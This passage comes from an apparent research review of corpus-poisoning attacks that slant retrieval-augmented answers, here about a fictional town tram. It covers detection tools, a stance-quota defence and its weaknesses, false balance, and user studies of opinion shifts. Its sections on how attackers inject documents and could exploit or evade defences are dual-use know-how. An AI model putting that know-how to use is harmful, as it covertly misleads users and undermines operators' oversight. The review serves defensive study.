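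Some of those flags may have been right, because a true claim can mislead. Two-thirds of the claims in the true group had a verdict of "mostly true", and some of those may have lacked important context. Since the test compared the model's ratings with verdicts on truth, it can't distinguish useful warnings about half-truths from false alarms.

*RCMN* (2026) studied misleading messages and found that models given only a claim and its context could often identify the communicator's intent and how readers would probably interpret the message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when this depended on omitted information or outside evidence. Selective-fact attacks also mislead by omitting information.

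### Tracing an answer to its documents

An operator who knows that an answer is wrong can trace it to the documents that caused it. RAGForensics, a system built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, does this after a user reports a question and its wrong answer. A language model judges whether each retrieved text pushes towards that answer, and the system removes the texts that do. It then retrieves more texts and repeats this until it has five that the model considers harmless.

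RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly across three datasets, and never missed more than 3.2% of the poisoned ones. It also stayed accurate when attackers wrote texts to fool the judging model. But all the tests used attacks designed to produce wrong answers, either with false passages or with planted instructions.

This method handles slanted answers poorly. A user may never complain about an answer in which every statement is true. If someone reports that an answer opposes the tram, the judging model has to assess whether each text encourages opposition, regardless of whether opposition is correct. Both honest and injected articles against the tram do this, so the system would keep removing them until it had five texts that didn't oppose the tram. The resulting answer would be slanted the other way.

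RAGForensics checks for innocent mistakes by removing the suspicious texts and having the system answer the question again. If the answer hasn't changed, the operator concludes that no attack caused it. This check wouldn't solve the problem here, because an answer about the tram would probably change after the system removed every opposing article, whether or not anyone had planted one.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes TRACE, a newer system that doesn't need a complaint. TRACE estimates which words in each passage most influence the start of the model's answer. If the same influential words recur across several passages and a second check confirms the pattern, it raises an alarm. The operator needs access to the parameters of the model used for the test.

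At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks in nearly all tests. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions and on 39% of questions where at least three honest passages supported the correct answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested with three models (20 alarms in 51 trials), but it suggests that honest passages can trigger alarms when they repeat the same points, as honest opponents of the tram will do with the cost and the closed street.

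The researchers acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish harmless agreement among passages from malicious agreement. They tested it only on false answers, and it may not transfer well to slanted ones, because a question like "Should Orrin build a tram?" has no short target answer that must recur in every passage.

### Signs of coordinated publication

Publishing records could provide evidence that the text doesn't. Ten articles against the tram would look more suspicious if they came from new websites with the same hidden owner than if ten established writers had published them over several years. A defender could compare publication dates, account histories, site ownership and copied passages.

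The attack studies provide little evidence on how well this would work. The researchers put documents directly into test corpora, so they didn't need believable accounts or publishing histories. Yang and colleagues leave consistency checks among documents from the same source to future work. TRACE looks for a kind of coordination within the text, but its results cover only repeated false answers.

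Attackers can also make coordination harder to spot by varying the evidence, framing and style of their passages, as in EBI. DiscourseFlip used ten documents per topic in a corpus averaging about 17,000 pieces of text per topic, so any burst of publishing would be small.

Honest writing can also come in bursts. A council vote might prompt a dozen columns in one week, and a shopkeepers' association might ask its members to write letters using the same figures. Similar timing and arguments are therefore weak evidence of an attack. A hidden common owner is stronger evidence because it means the writers only appear to be independent.

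### Asking the same questions after each update

An operator can also look for changes in the answers without first identifying suspicious text. They ask a fixed set of questions before and after each corpus update, using the same generator and settings, and compare the stance of each pair of answers. If many answers move in one direction, the operator can examine the new documents that reached the top five search results.

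Gong and colleagues used this design to measure DiscourseFlip, and their results give a rough idea of what a monitor could detect. With BGE embeddings and Llama 3.1, the attack would move about 11 to 13 answers out of 40 towards its target, compared with about two by chance, which should be easy to notice. With Qwen embeddings, the attack would move about five, which would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

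A real monitor might detect less, because the attacker in these tests tuned the documents on the test questions. An operator should therefore keep the monitoring questions private. The questions should also cover related subjects, as DiscourseFlip does.

Honest updates are a bigger problem, because answers should become less favourable if, for example, the expected cost of the tram doubles. The operator could find the source that caused the change by rerunning the questions while leaving out new documents from one source at a time, but this wouldn't show whether that source was an attacker or the newspaper that broke the story. Gong and colleagues measured only the effect of injected documents, so their results don't show how often ordinary news would set off a false alarm.

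### Slant and intent

Software can already detect slant fairly well. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to label documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and tested it only on topics absent from its training data. It identified the intended side of 90.5% of the 588 injected documents. Across all the documents it labelled, it was best at recognising neutral text, and most of its errors confused support with opposition.

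These results are the best detection evidence on largely true passages, because annotators had checked a sample of the injected documents against their sources. But the classifier detects only which side a document takes, not whether an attacker added it. The original collection contained 1,478 documents that took a side, and the largest attack added 294. If an operator flagged every one-sided document, about 83% of the flagged documents would come from the original collection, even with a perfect classifier.

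More accurate text analysis can't fully solve this problem. An attacker could copy an honest column about the tram and publish it on another site. A detector that uses only the text has to give both copies the same score, although one is a resident's opinion and the other is part of a covert campaign.

OmiGraph's explanations of why a writer omitted something have the same limitation. They are guesses, and the writer may not have known the missing fact. A meaningless string tuned to a retriever is better evidence of intent, because it has no obvious use to a human reader. But it shows only that someone wanted the page to rank highly, which ordinary marketers also want. To show that someone meant to manipulate answers covertly, an investigator would usually need evidence from outside the text, such as payments, messages or control of supposedly independent accounts.

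## Balancing the evidence before the model answers

An operator who can't tell which articles about Orrin's tram an attacker planted can still control how many articles from each side reach the generator. If the generator receives as much material for the tram as against it, a large number of opposing articles should matter less, whoever wrote them. Yang and colleagues built a defence based on this idea and tested it against their source-supported documents. The defence runs between the retriever and the generator, so an operator can add it without changing either.

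### Two for, two against and one neutral

The defence has five steps:

1. The retriever ranks 50 documents for the question, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. Working down the ranking, the software takes the first two supporting documents, the first two opposing ones and the first neutral one.
3. If the top 20 don't contain enough documents of one kind, the software looks for more between ranks 21 and 50.
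4. If places are still empty, the software fills them with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever side they take.
5. The generator receives the five documents with an extra instruction. It warns that the documents may favour one position, and asks the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and to reflect the disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

Suppose an attacker has injected three articles against the tram, and they rank first, second and fifth.

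| Rank | Document | Label | Top five | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injected article on the cost | Opposing | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Injected article on street closures | Opposing | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Council report on journey times | Supporting | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Shopkeeper's column | Opposing | Yes | No |
| 5 | Injected article on council debt | Opposing | Yes | No |
| 6 | Encyclopedia entry on Orrin's transport | Neutral | No | Yes |
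| 7–20 | Other articles | Opposing or neutral | No | No |
| 27 | Commuter's letter | Supporting | No | Yes |

Without the defence, the generator receives four opposing documents and one supporting document, for an average stance of −0.6. The defence brings the average to 0, but it keeps two of the three injected articles and drops the shopkeeper's honest column, because it selects documents only by stance and rank.

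The software can't always fill the quota. At the highest dose, Yang and colleagues ran 210 questions on each of two poisoned corpora, and in 10 of those 420 cases the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50. All ten were about standardised testing or selling birth control over the counter. In one birth control case, the generator received three supporting documents and two opposing ones, all genuine, and its answer supported over-the-counter sales, as it did without the defence.

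### Balancing and the instruction compared

Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator. The table gives stance scores at the highest dose, where injected documents made up 18.9% of the arguments on an average topic.

| Defence | Supporting documents injected | Opposing documents injected |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction alone | +0.256 | −0.291 |
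| Balancing alone | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing had the larger effect in both directions. This makes sense because an instruction can't supply arguments that the generator never received.

The instruction helped much more against supporting documents than against opposing ones. Part of its effect may come from making Claude less willing to support any position. In the tests with opposing documents, adding the instruction to balanced evidence moved the score slightly towards opposition at all four doses, and below 0 at three of them (from +0.048 to −0.034 at the 14.4% dose). Each shift is small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that the instruction does more than balance the two sides.

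The full defence moved the score 0.11 to 0.35 closer to 0 across the four doses and both directions. The evidence is weakest at the lowest dose, where the attack had shifted the answers least and the intervals around the improvement included 0.

The defence also worked with the four other generators. When supporting documents were injected, their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 without the defence and from +0.045 to +0.063 with it. When opposing documents were injected, the defended scores ranged from −0.034 to +0.043. The small leans that remained may come from the models themselves.

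For these four models, the widths of the reported intervals suggest that the scores near 0 came mostly from neutral answers rather than an even split between the two sides. If the questions were independent, only about 6% to 22% of the defended answers took a side. Without the defence, at least 32% to 50% must have done so in the tests with supporting documents, because a stance score can't exceed the share of answers that take a side. With the defence, a resident who asks about the tram would therefore usually get an account of the disagreement without a verdict, which seems right for this question.

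### Labels, delay and ordinary answers

The quota depends on accurate labels from a classifier with 355 million parameters, far fewer than a modern generator has. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each kind of document it finds with how often that label is correct, was 0.97 for neutral documents, 0.86 for supporting ones and 0.85 for opposing ones.

Those errors add up over five documents. At least one of the five had the wrong label for 30.5% of questions when the attacker injected supporting documents and 23.3% when the attacker injected opposing ones. With balancing alone, the remaining lean towards an opposing attacker's side was 0.24 higher for questions with a labelling error than for the rest. There was no clear difference for a supporting attacker, or for either attacker once the instruction was added. The questions with errors may have been harder in other ways,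 so the gap doesn't measure the harm from the errors alone.

In one case the defence made the evidence worse. The classifier mistook two documents in favour of voting machines for opposing ones, and they took both places meant for opposing documents. The generator received four supporting documents, all injected, and one neutral document, although the top 20 had contained seven opposing documents. Without the defence, only three of the documents it received were injected.

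The defence adds little delay on suitable hardware. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude typically took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16%. If the software had to classify all 50 documents, it took 3.8 seconds on the ordinary processor. The defence makes no extra calls to a large language model.

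On an unpoisoned corpus, the full defence left the stance score almost unchanged, at +0.033 compared with +0.043 without it. GPT-5.4 rated the defended answers higher for relevance (4.88 out of 5, up from 4.72) and for coverage of the arguments (4.51, up from 4.00). Its ratings for accuracy and support from the sources each fell by less than 0.04, well within the margin of error. Two human raters gave the defended answers slightly higher average marks on all four measures but agreed on which answer was better overall for only 60% of the pairs.

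All of these questions were about public controversies, so the ratings don't show how the defence affects answers to ordinary questions. If a resident asked for a bus timetable, the software would keep the top neutral document and then search as far as rank 50 for opinions about buses. An operator would need a way to switch the quota off for such questions.

### Why variety is not balance

A simpler approach is to choose documents that differ from one another. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998 and needs no stance labels. It picks documents one at a time, each time taking the document d with the highest value of

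λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, q is the question and s ranges over the documents already chosen. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises repetition. The setting λ controls the trade-off between them, and researchers often use 0.5.

Suppose MMR has already chosen an article that calls the tram too expensive. One remaining candidate argues that the tram is worth its cost. Its relevance is 0.85, but its similarity to the chosen article is 0.90 because both discuss the same budget. Another candidate opposes the tram because of noise, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.60. With relevance and similarity weighted equally, the supporting article scores 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025 and the opposing one scores 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so MMR chooses a second article against the tram. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point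 out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that texts with opposite opinions often share a vocabulary, so their embeddings can be very similar.

Yang and colleagues compared MMR with their quota at the highest dose, without the extra instruction. They also tried picking five of the top 20 documents at random.

| Selection | Injected documents in the five, supporting attack | Stance score | Injected documents in the five, opposing attack | Stance score |
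|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.74 | +0.373 | 1.42 | −0.325 |
| Random five | 1.27 | +0.330 | 1.15 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.05 | +0.197 | 0.90 | −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18 | +0.153 | 0.99 | +0.038 |

MMR let in fewer injected documents than the quota but left a clearly larger lean when the attacker opposed the position. When the attacker supported it, the 0.04 difference in lean could easily be chance. The larger lean in the first case probably arose because MMR let in honest documents that happened to take the attacker's side. Counting the supporting and opposing documents MMR selected would test this, but the study reports only how many were injected.

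MMR still removed about half of the lean in each direction, which is a good result for a method that doesn't take stance into account. It was also at a disadvantage because it could choose only from the top 20 documents, while the quota could choose from the top 50. Yang and colleagues didn't combine MMR with the instruction, so it isn't fair to compare its results with the strong results of the full defence.

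MMR did less well against Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI). Wu and Saxena compare BiasDef, their filter based on slant, with each alternative. Their ratios imply that MMR reduced the average shift in answers by about a third, and that SMART, which also uses a model to detect contradictions between passages, reduced it by about 40%. Both methods kept more of the relevant genuine passages when the attacker injected ten passages rather than one. A single injected passage has no near-copies to penalise, so selecting for variety protects better against many injected passages than against one.

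By the same ratios, BRRA, which adds random noise to the question's embedding, reduced the shift in answers by only about 5%. Wu and Saxena say this is because noise barely changes the direction of a high-dimensional embedding, which would keep its cosine similarity to the original above 0.9. But in their settings the noise has the same magnitude as the embedding, and in so many dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the similarity should be about 1/√2, or 0.71. A change that large would also explain why the method retrieved so much irrelevant material.

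Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had proposed the noisy search in *Bias Amplification in RAG* as one half of a defence against an attack that strengthens stereotypes. The other half tells the generator to be fair and then picks the fairest of several answers. In eight tests on gender stereotypes, noise alone reduced biased answers in seven and the full defence reduced them in all eight, though it did worse than noise alone in two. The reported rates look like fractions of about a dozen questions, so these results are very rough.

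### When equal shares mislead

Retrieval can be unbalanced even without an attacker. Agrawal and colleagues cite one benchmark in which retrievers favoured supporting texts about 58.5% of the time, and another in which retrievers found every perspective on a question in only 40% of cases. A quota for each perspective would correct some of this imbalance, but equal numbers are a poor goal when the evidence favours one side.

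Journalists call this problem false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or clear evidence for one side. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* reports that after the US president warned about the drug in September 2025, some coverage treated his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

A quota could easily produce the same kind of answer. Suppose 95 passages in a corpus support a vaccine's safety and 5 dispute it. If the retriever finds at least two from each side, the quota gives the dissenting 5% two of the five places, or 40%. The five documents the generator receives don't show the original proportions. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes human readers in a similar position, where even a rational reader can draw a false conclusion because a balanced report may be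 their only evidence of where experts stand.

Experiments with readers mostly support this worry. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change. But *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* found that falsely balanced reports largely had no effect on beliefs about voter fraud around the 2020 US election. One possible reason is that many Americans had already made up their minds about fraud, whereas fewer people have a firm idea of how many climate scientists agree.

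A generator might resist false balance by using what it learned in training. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models shift to false balance when a user expresses scepticism about science. None of the three models did, and a Llama model asserted the consensus about three times as often. The test varied the user's attitude, not the documents. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the generator had to answer only from the documents, which left it little room to resist in this way. Their extra instruction asks for balance only if a question is "genuinely contested", but they didn't test it on a settled question.

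### How an attacker could use the quota

The quota limits each side to two places, but an attacker who supports one side can try to fill both of that side's places with injected documents. In the tram example, the injected articles took both opposing places by ranking above the shopkeeper's column. The same thing happened to some extent in the real tests, where about one injected document per question still reached Claude.

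The quota can also make an injected document easier to retrieve. Normally a document must reach the top five, but if few honest documents take the attacker's side, the software will search down to rank 50 to fill the quota. This is most dangerous on settled questions, where the attacker's documents may be almost the only ones on their side. Even if they ranked 30th and 40th, the quota would pass them to the generator.

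The software also doesn't check how good the arguments are. An attacker who opposes the tram could try to fill the supporting places with weak arguments for it, so that the generator receives two strong objections and two weak defences, all correctly labelled and equal in number. The voting machine case shows that mislabelled documents can also take the other side's places, although there it happened by accident. Yang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the quota, so their results describe one who doesn't try to exploit it.

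### Contested questions, better sources and visible proportions

The simplest reply to the false-balance objection is to use the quota only on contested questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* supports this distinction, since it attributes the problem to applying balance to verifiable facts as well as to opinions. Yang and colleagues showed how the quota performs after someone has sorted the questions correctly, but they didn't test software that does the sorting.

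Sorting is hard because many questions mix facts and values. Whether Orrin's schools should require a vaccine depends partly on its safety, which evidence can settle, and partly on how much the town values parental choice. A quota suits only the second part, which evidence can't settle. The sorting method also needs protection from attackers. If software treats a question as contested whenever it finds documents on both sides, an attacker can make a settled question look contested by publishing a few articles. A list kept by editors would be safer, but it would probably not include questions about a small town's tram.

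An operator could also give more weight to better sources. Within each side, the software could choose the most reliable documents instead of the highest-ranked ones, so the shopkeeper's column might replace an anonymous article. This would make it harder for an attacker to fill one side's places. Between sides, the software could give more weight to the one with stronger evidence, as *A dangerous balancing act* recommends for science journalism. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and Saxena tested source weighting. It could also misjudge sources, since a new local website may be honest and an attacker may be able to edit a trusted wiki.

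Another approach represents opinions in proportion to how common they are. Agrawal et al. tested a system that uses a language model to tag documents with the opinions they express before indexing them. On seller forums and hotel reviews, the sentiment of the retrieved documents was 18% to 48% closer to that of the whole corpus than with ordinary retrieval. Five of their colleagues compared answers to 48 questions about the forums and preferred the new system's answers 79% of the time.

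Some of that gain came from better search rather than better balance. On the forums, the share of retrieved documents that mentioned the right subject rose from 25% to 35%. More importantly, the method treats the corpus as a fair sample of opinion, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. If a corpus has ten articles on each side of the tram question and an attacker adds ten against the tram, the target for proportional retrieval becomes two-thirds opposed. The quota limits the effect of the added articles, but it exaggerates tiny minority views that proportional retrieval would keep small. An operator could avoid this choice only by knowing the true distribution of opinion or evidence from outside the corpus.

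Operators could also show readers how opinion divides. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this idea under favourable conditions by showing participants exactly how many film critics liked a film, or how many economists agreed with a statement. Some participants also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had chosen them. Those who read the comments were worse at telling strong consensus from weak, and less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide policy.

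Accurate numbers therefore didn't fully cancel the effect of two opposing comments. Everyone in these experiments saw the numbers, so the results don't show how much the numbers helped. Other studies suggest that they help. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that describing how expert opinion was split reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims created. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, information about the consensus was the most effective protection against falsely balanced articles. A RAG system would have to take its numbers from surveys or expert panels, because a count of documents in the corpus would include the attacker's.

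Giving the stronger side more voices may not be enough. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some debates had three science advocates and three deniers, and others had five advocates and one denier. They found no evidence that the five-to-one majority reduced the harm to viewers' attitudes, even in an experiment where all the guests spoke. Explaining false balance to viewers before the debate did reduce the harm. An operator could easily put a similar explanation above a balanced answer. However, the experiments took place in a laboratory, and Schmid and colleagues caution that the results may hold only for highly educated people such as university students.

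## What slanted answers do to readers

A slanted answer does harm only if it changes what someone thinks or does, and a reader may skim it, disagree with it or forget it. Gong and colleagues tested this in two small user studies with students, one for Topic-FlipRAG, which edits documents to suit many questions on one topic, and one for DiscourseFlip, which also slants related subjects. Much larger experiments on AI summaries, writing assistants and chatbots give a better idea of how much one-sided material influences people, though none of them involved a poisoned corpus.

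### The Topic-FlipRAG students

For the Topic-FlipRAG study, Gong and colleagues split 54 college students into two groups of 27. One group used a clean question-answering system. The other used a system whose documents the researchers had edited to favour vegetarianism and oppose the colonisation of space. The students didn't know the purpose of the study. Each student had three exchanges with the system on each topic, then rated their own position on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

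On whether people should become vegetarian, the clean group averaged 0.45 and the other group 0.61. On whether humans should colonise space, the clean group averaged 0.76 and the other 0.59. These gaps of 0.16 and 0.17 are the basis for the paper's claim of shifts "exceeding 16%". The percentage is a share of the whole scale, about one of the six steps between its ends, not the share of students who changed their minds.

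The students gave ratings only at the end, so the study can't show that any particular student changed their mind. The two groups may also have differed from the start, and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers assigned students at random. The evidence for an effect is stronger because the gaps between the groups ran in opposite directions on the two topics, as the attacker intended. A group that simply tended to give high ratings would have scored higher on both.

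With 27 people per group, the averages are also imprecise. If the students' opinions varied about as much as those in a large experiment on AI search summaries (described below), the 95% interval around each gap would extend about 0.16 on either side. The true effect could then be anywhere from roughly zero to a third of the scale.

### The DiscourseFlip students

The DiscourseFlip study had 81 students in three groups. Two groups rated their opinions of Joe Biden and LeBron James before and after four exchanges about each man. One of these groups used a clean system and the other used an attacked one. The third group used the attacked system and judged whether its answers looked normal or deliberately manipulated.

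Gong and colleagues report that 51.85% of the students who rated their opinions with the attacked system moved in the intended direction, which matches 14 students out of 27. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 69%. They give one figure for two topics and don't explain whether a student had to move on both to be counted.

Some students would have shifted their opinions without an attack. The researchers describe opinions in the clean group as largely stable, but they don't state how many students in that group shifted in the same direction. If seven or more did, a standard test wouldn't show a significant difference between the two groups.

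An experiment with groups of nearly the same size suggests that such movement is common. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. The share who changed their opinion was 31% with a balanced chatbot, 33% with one that always agreed with them, and 59% with one that always disagreed. These figures count changes in any direction, so the rate of chance movement towards one chosen side should be lower than 31%. With groups this small, even the difference between 59% and 33% wasn't statistically significant.

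The average shifts in the DiscourseFlip study were 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James, but it isn't clear what these are percentages of. If 27 people each give one whole-number rating on a seven-point scale, their average can change only in steps of about 0.6% of the scale. Neither figure is a multiple of that step, so they may instead be percentages of the starting average. Then a 22.57% shift from a starting score of 0.5 would move the average by only 0.11 of the scale.

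The students who looked for manipulation had mixed success.

| What the students concluded | Answers about Biden | Answers about James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation aimed at the true target | 6 (22%) | 2 (7%) |
| Manipulation aimed at something else | 14 (52%) | 11 (41%) |
| Normal answers | 7 (26%) | 14 (52%) |

The attack was hardly imperceptible, since 20 of the 27 students suspected some kind of manipulation in the answers about Biden, and 13 did in the answers about James. Few could name the target, although the intervals are again wide (11% to 41% for Biden and 2% to 23% for James). The paper treats the second and third rows together as evidence that the attack is well hidden, because over 85% of judgments missed the target, but this measure leaves out students' more general suspicions.

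It is unknown how much of this suspicion came from actually detecting manipulation, because no group looked for manipulation in answers that had none. People who are asked to find bias may well find it even where there is none. Ordinary readers aren't asked to look for it, so they would probably notice less.

Neither study reports whether the shifts lasted beyond the session or affected anything the students did. Methods from two other studies would make a future test stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured opinions with three questions on a 0–100 scale before and after exposure, and randomly assigned people to either a conversation or a fixed message. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), participants knew whether they had a chat box, but not which model it used or which way it was expected to lean.

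### One-sided summaries of balanced results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the large experiment that comes closest to a selective-fact attack. The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, which mentioned either only the benefits or only the harms.

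Each summary contained only information already on the page, so its effect came from selecting some of that information and making it prominent. On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 points and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.40. Each shift is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). An experiment with two groups of 27 would detect an effect of that size only about 15% of the time, so small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

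This result counts against Wu and Saxena's conjecture that an attacker is unlikely to shift beliefs through framing and choice of evidence alone. The sample summary about raw milk emphasizes possible health benefits without telling anyone to drink it. However, the summaries left out one side completely, which is a heavier slant than giving it less space. Some of the material was also factually wrong, as the researchers told participants afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence on one-sided selection, but it doesn't test true statements alone.

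The harm summaries also shifted people's stated intentions and their support for policies, by about a third of a point each. The benefit summaries had smaller effects on both, which could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report an influence on all three outcomes because they tested the two kinds of summary jointly. The results don't show that warnings of harm persuade better, because the difference between the two kinds wasn't significant either.

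Harm summaries lowered attitudes slightly more, by a further 0.26 points, when they appeared at the top of the page rather than in the middle. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews similar findings on the "search engine manipulation effect", in which prominently ranked viewpoints shift attitudes, particularly among people without strong opinions and often without their noticing. It also cites evidence that direct answers discourage people from exploring the other results, so a resident who gets a paragraph about Orrin's tram may never see the articles it leaves out.

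### Slanted help with writing, and chatbots that argue

People can also absorb a slant while they write. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Some participants wrote short essays with an assistant that suggested one-sided ways to finish their sentences. These participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

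The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions did as fixed text, so part of the effect came from people working the ideas into their own writing. Someone who only reads a RAG answer is more like the fixed-text group, so the half-point figure probably overstates the effect on them. The figure is more relevant to someone who uses a RAG system to draft a letter to the council.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits well with how selected facts could steer readers. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that an opinionated assistant had already filtered. Each choice could be sensible, and the essay could still end up one-sided.

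A chatbot that argues openly can have a much larger effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Among people who were not warned about the model, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

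This figure compares people's ratings before and after the conversation, and the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. The researchers also selected people who agreed at least moderately with the belief. Some of them had probably given an unusually high rating the first time and would have given a lower one later even without the conversation. The conversation's effect may therefore be smaller than 1.20 points.

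The table puts these results on a common footing by dividing each shift by the length of its scale.

| What people used | Participants | Compared with | Shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| System attacked with Topic-FlipRAG | 54 | People using a clean system | 16% to 17% |
| One-sided AI search summary | 2,004 | People shown no summary | 8% |
| One-sided writing assistant | 2,582 | People without the assistant | About 12% |
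| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 2,144 | The same people beforehand | 30% |

The Topic-FlipRAG result is about twice the effect of a search summary, but the topics and questions differ too much for a strict ranking. Three rounds of questions might well affect readers more than one short paragraph does, but chance could also explain the gap.

Readers don't always move towards the view a chatbot's answer favours. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a small exploratory experiment on defence spending, found a backfire effect.

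All the shifts in the table come from ratings that people gave soon after the exposure, so the shifts could have faded within a day or lasted for years.

### Small effects and large audiences

A weak effect can matter if enough people are exposed to it. The best evidence comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in May 2024. They defined a story's impact as a combination of how persuasive it was and how many people saw it.

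MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. The more strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful, the more it lowered that intention. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that many Facebook users saw in early 2021, and combined each prediction with the link's number of views.

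Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. These were more persuasive per view, but they got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. A simple calculation with figures from CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, shows what this does to their impact. False claims lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points, and Facebook had roughly 233 million US users:

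average impact per user = 1.5 × 8.7 million / 233 million ≈ 0.06 points

The published estimate is 0.05 points for stories flagged as false and 2.28 points, or 46 times as much, for sceptical stories that nobody had flagged. If an unflagged story had half the effect of a false one, the unflagged stories would need about 700 million views to reach 2.28 points, which fits CIDRAP's description of hundreds of millions.

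Slanted answers can mislead readers through what they imply, as a news headline can. One article's headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that health officials were investigating. The headline implied a connection, although the text said the cause of death was uncertain. The article had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together.

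Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* compares stories flagged by fact-checkers with unflagged sceptical ones. It calls the unflagged stories factual, but fact-checkers can't check everything, so some may have contained errors. The 2.28 points are also a prediction, since the researchers tested only 130 headlines, and simply multiplying effect by views assumes that a person's tenth sceptical headline has as much effect as the first.

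The same reasoning applies to a steering attack, except that the number of readers exposed depends on what the system retrieves. Suppose a slanted answer moves its reader by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the search summaries did, and an attack slants 30% of the answers on a topic. The average shift among everyone who asks is then 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075 standard deviations. Nobody would notice a shift this small when talking to one person. Across millions of users the combined effect could be substantial, though no study has measured an attack on that scale.

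### Citations, warnings and prior knowledge

Citations are little help against omissions, because a reader who follows a link to an injected article will find the same claims there. The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some direct evidence, since the summary influenced participants even though sources on both sides appeared on the same page. Participants couldn't open those sources, and the web addresses were fictitious, so real citations might help more. But citations can help only readers who use them, and most social media users probably never click through to a story, according to MIT Sloan's account of the Facebook study.

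Warnings had no detectable benefit in the writing experiments, whether they came before or after the task. Specific warnings worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where telling people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party reduced the change in their beliefs by 23%. A stronger version, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to a politician from that party, reduced it by 28%. Both worked significantly better than a general message that models have biases and that AI companies try to correct them.

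People who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they may have resisted because they had a reason to look for counterarguments. A reader of a finished answer has less opportunity to argue. More importantly, the chatbot in this experiment was defending a view most economists hold, so the warning made people more likely to keep a belief that experts reject. The warning also lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. A notice above every RAG answer could also lower trust, making honest answers less persuasive along with slanted ones.

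Knowing about a subject seems to make readers harder to sway in some cases. In the search experiment, the effect of the benefit summaries on attitudes shrank by 0.19 points for each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale. At that rate, it would disappear for someone about two points above average. Familiarity did not clearly change the effect of the harm summaries on attitudes. Participants rated their own familiarity after seeing the page, so their ratings may partly reflect how well informed the summary made them feel. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in several of the comparisons.

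### From opinions to votes and vaccinations

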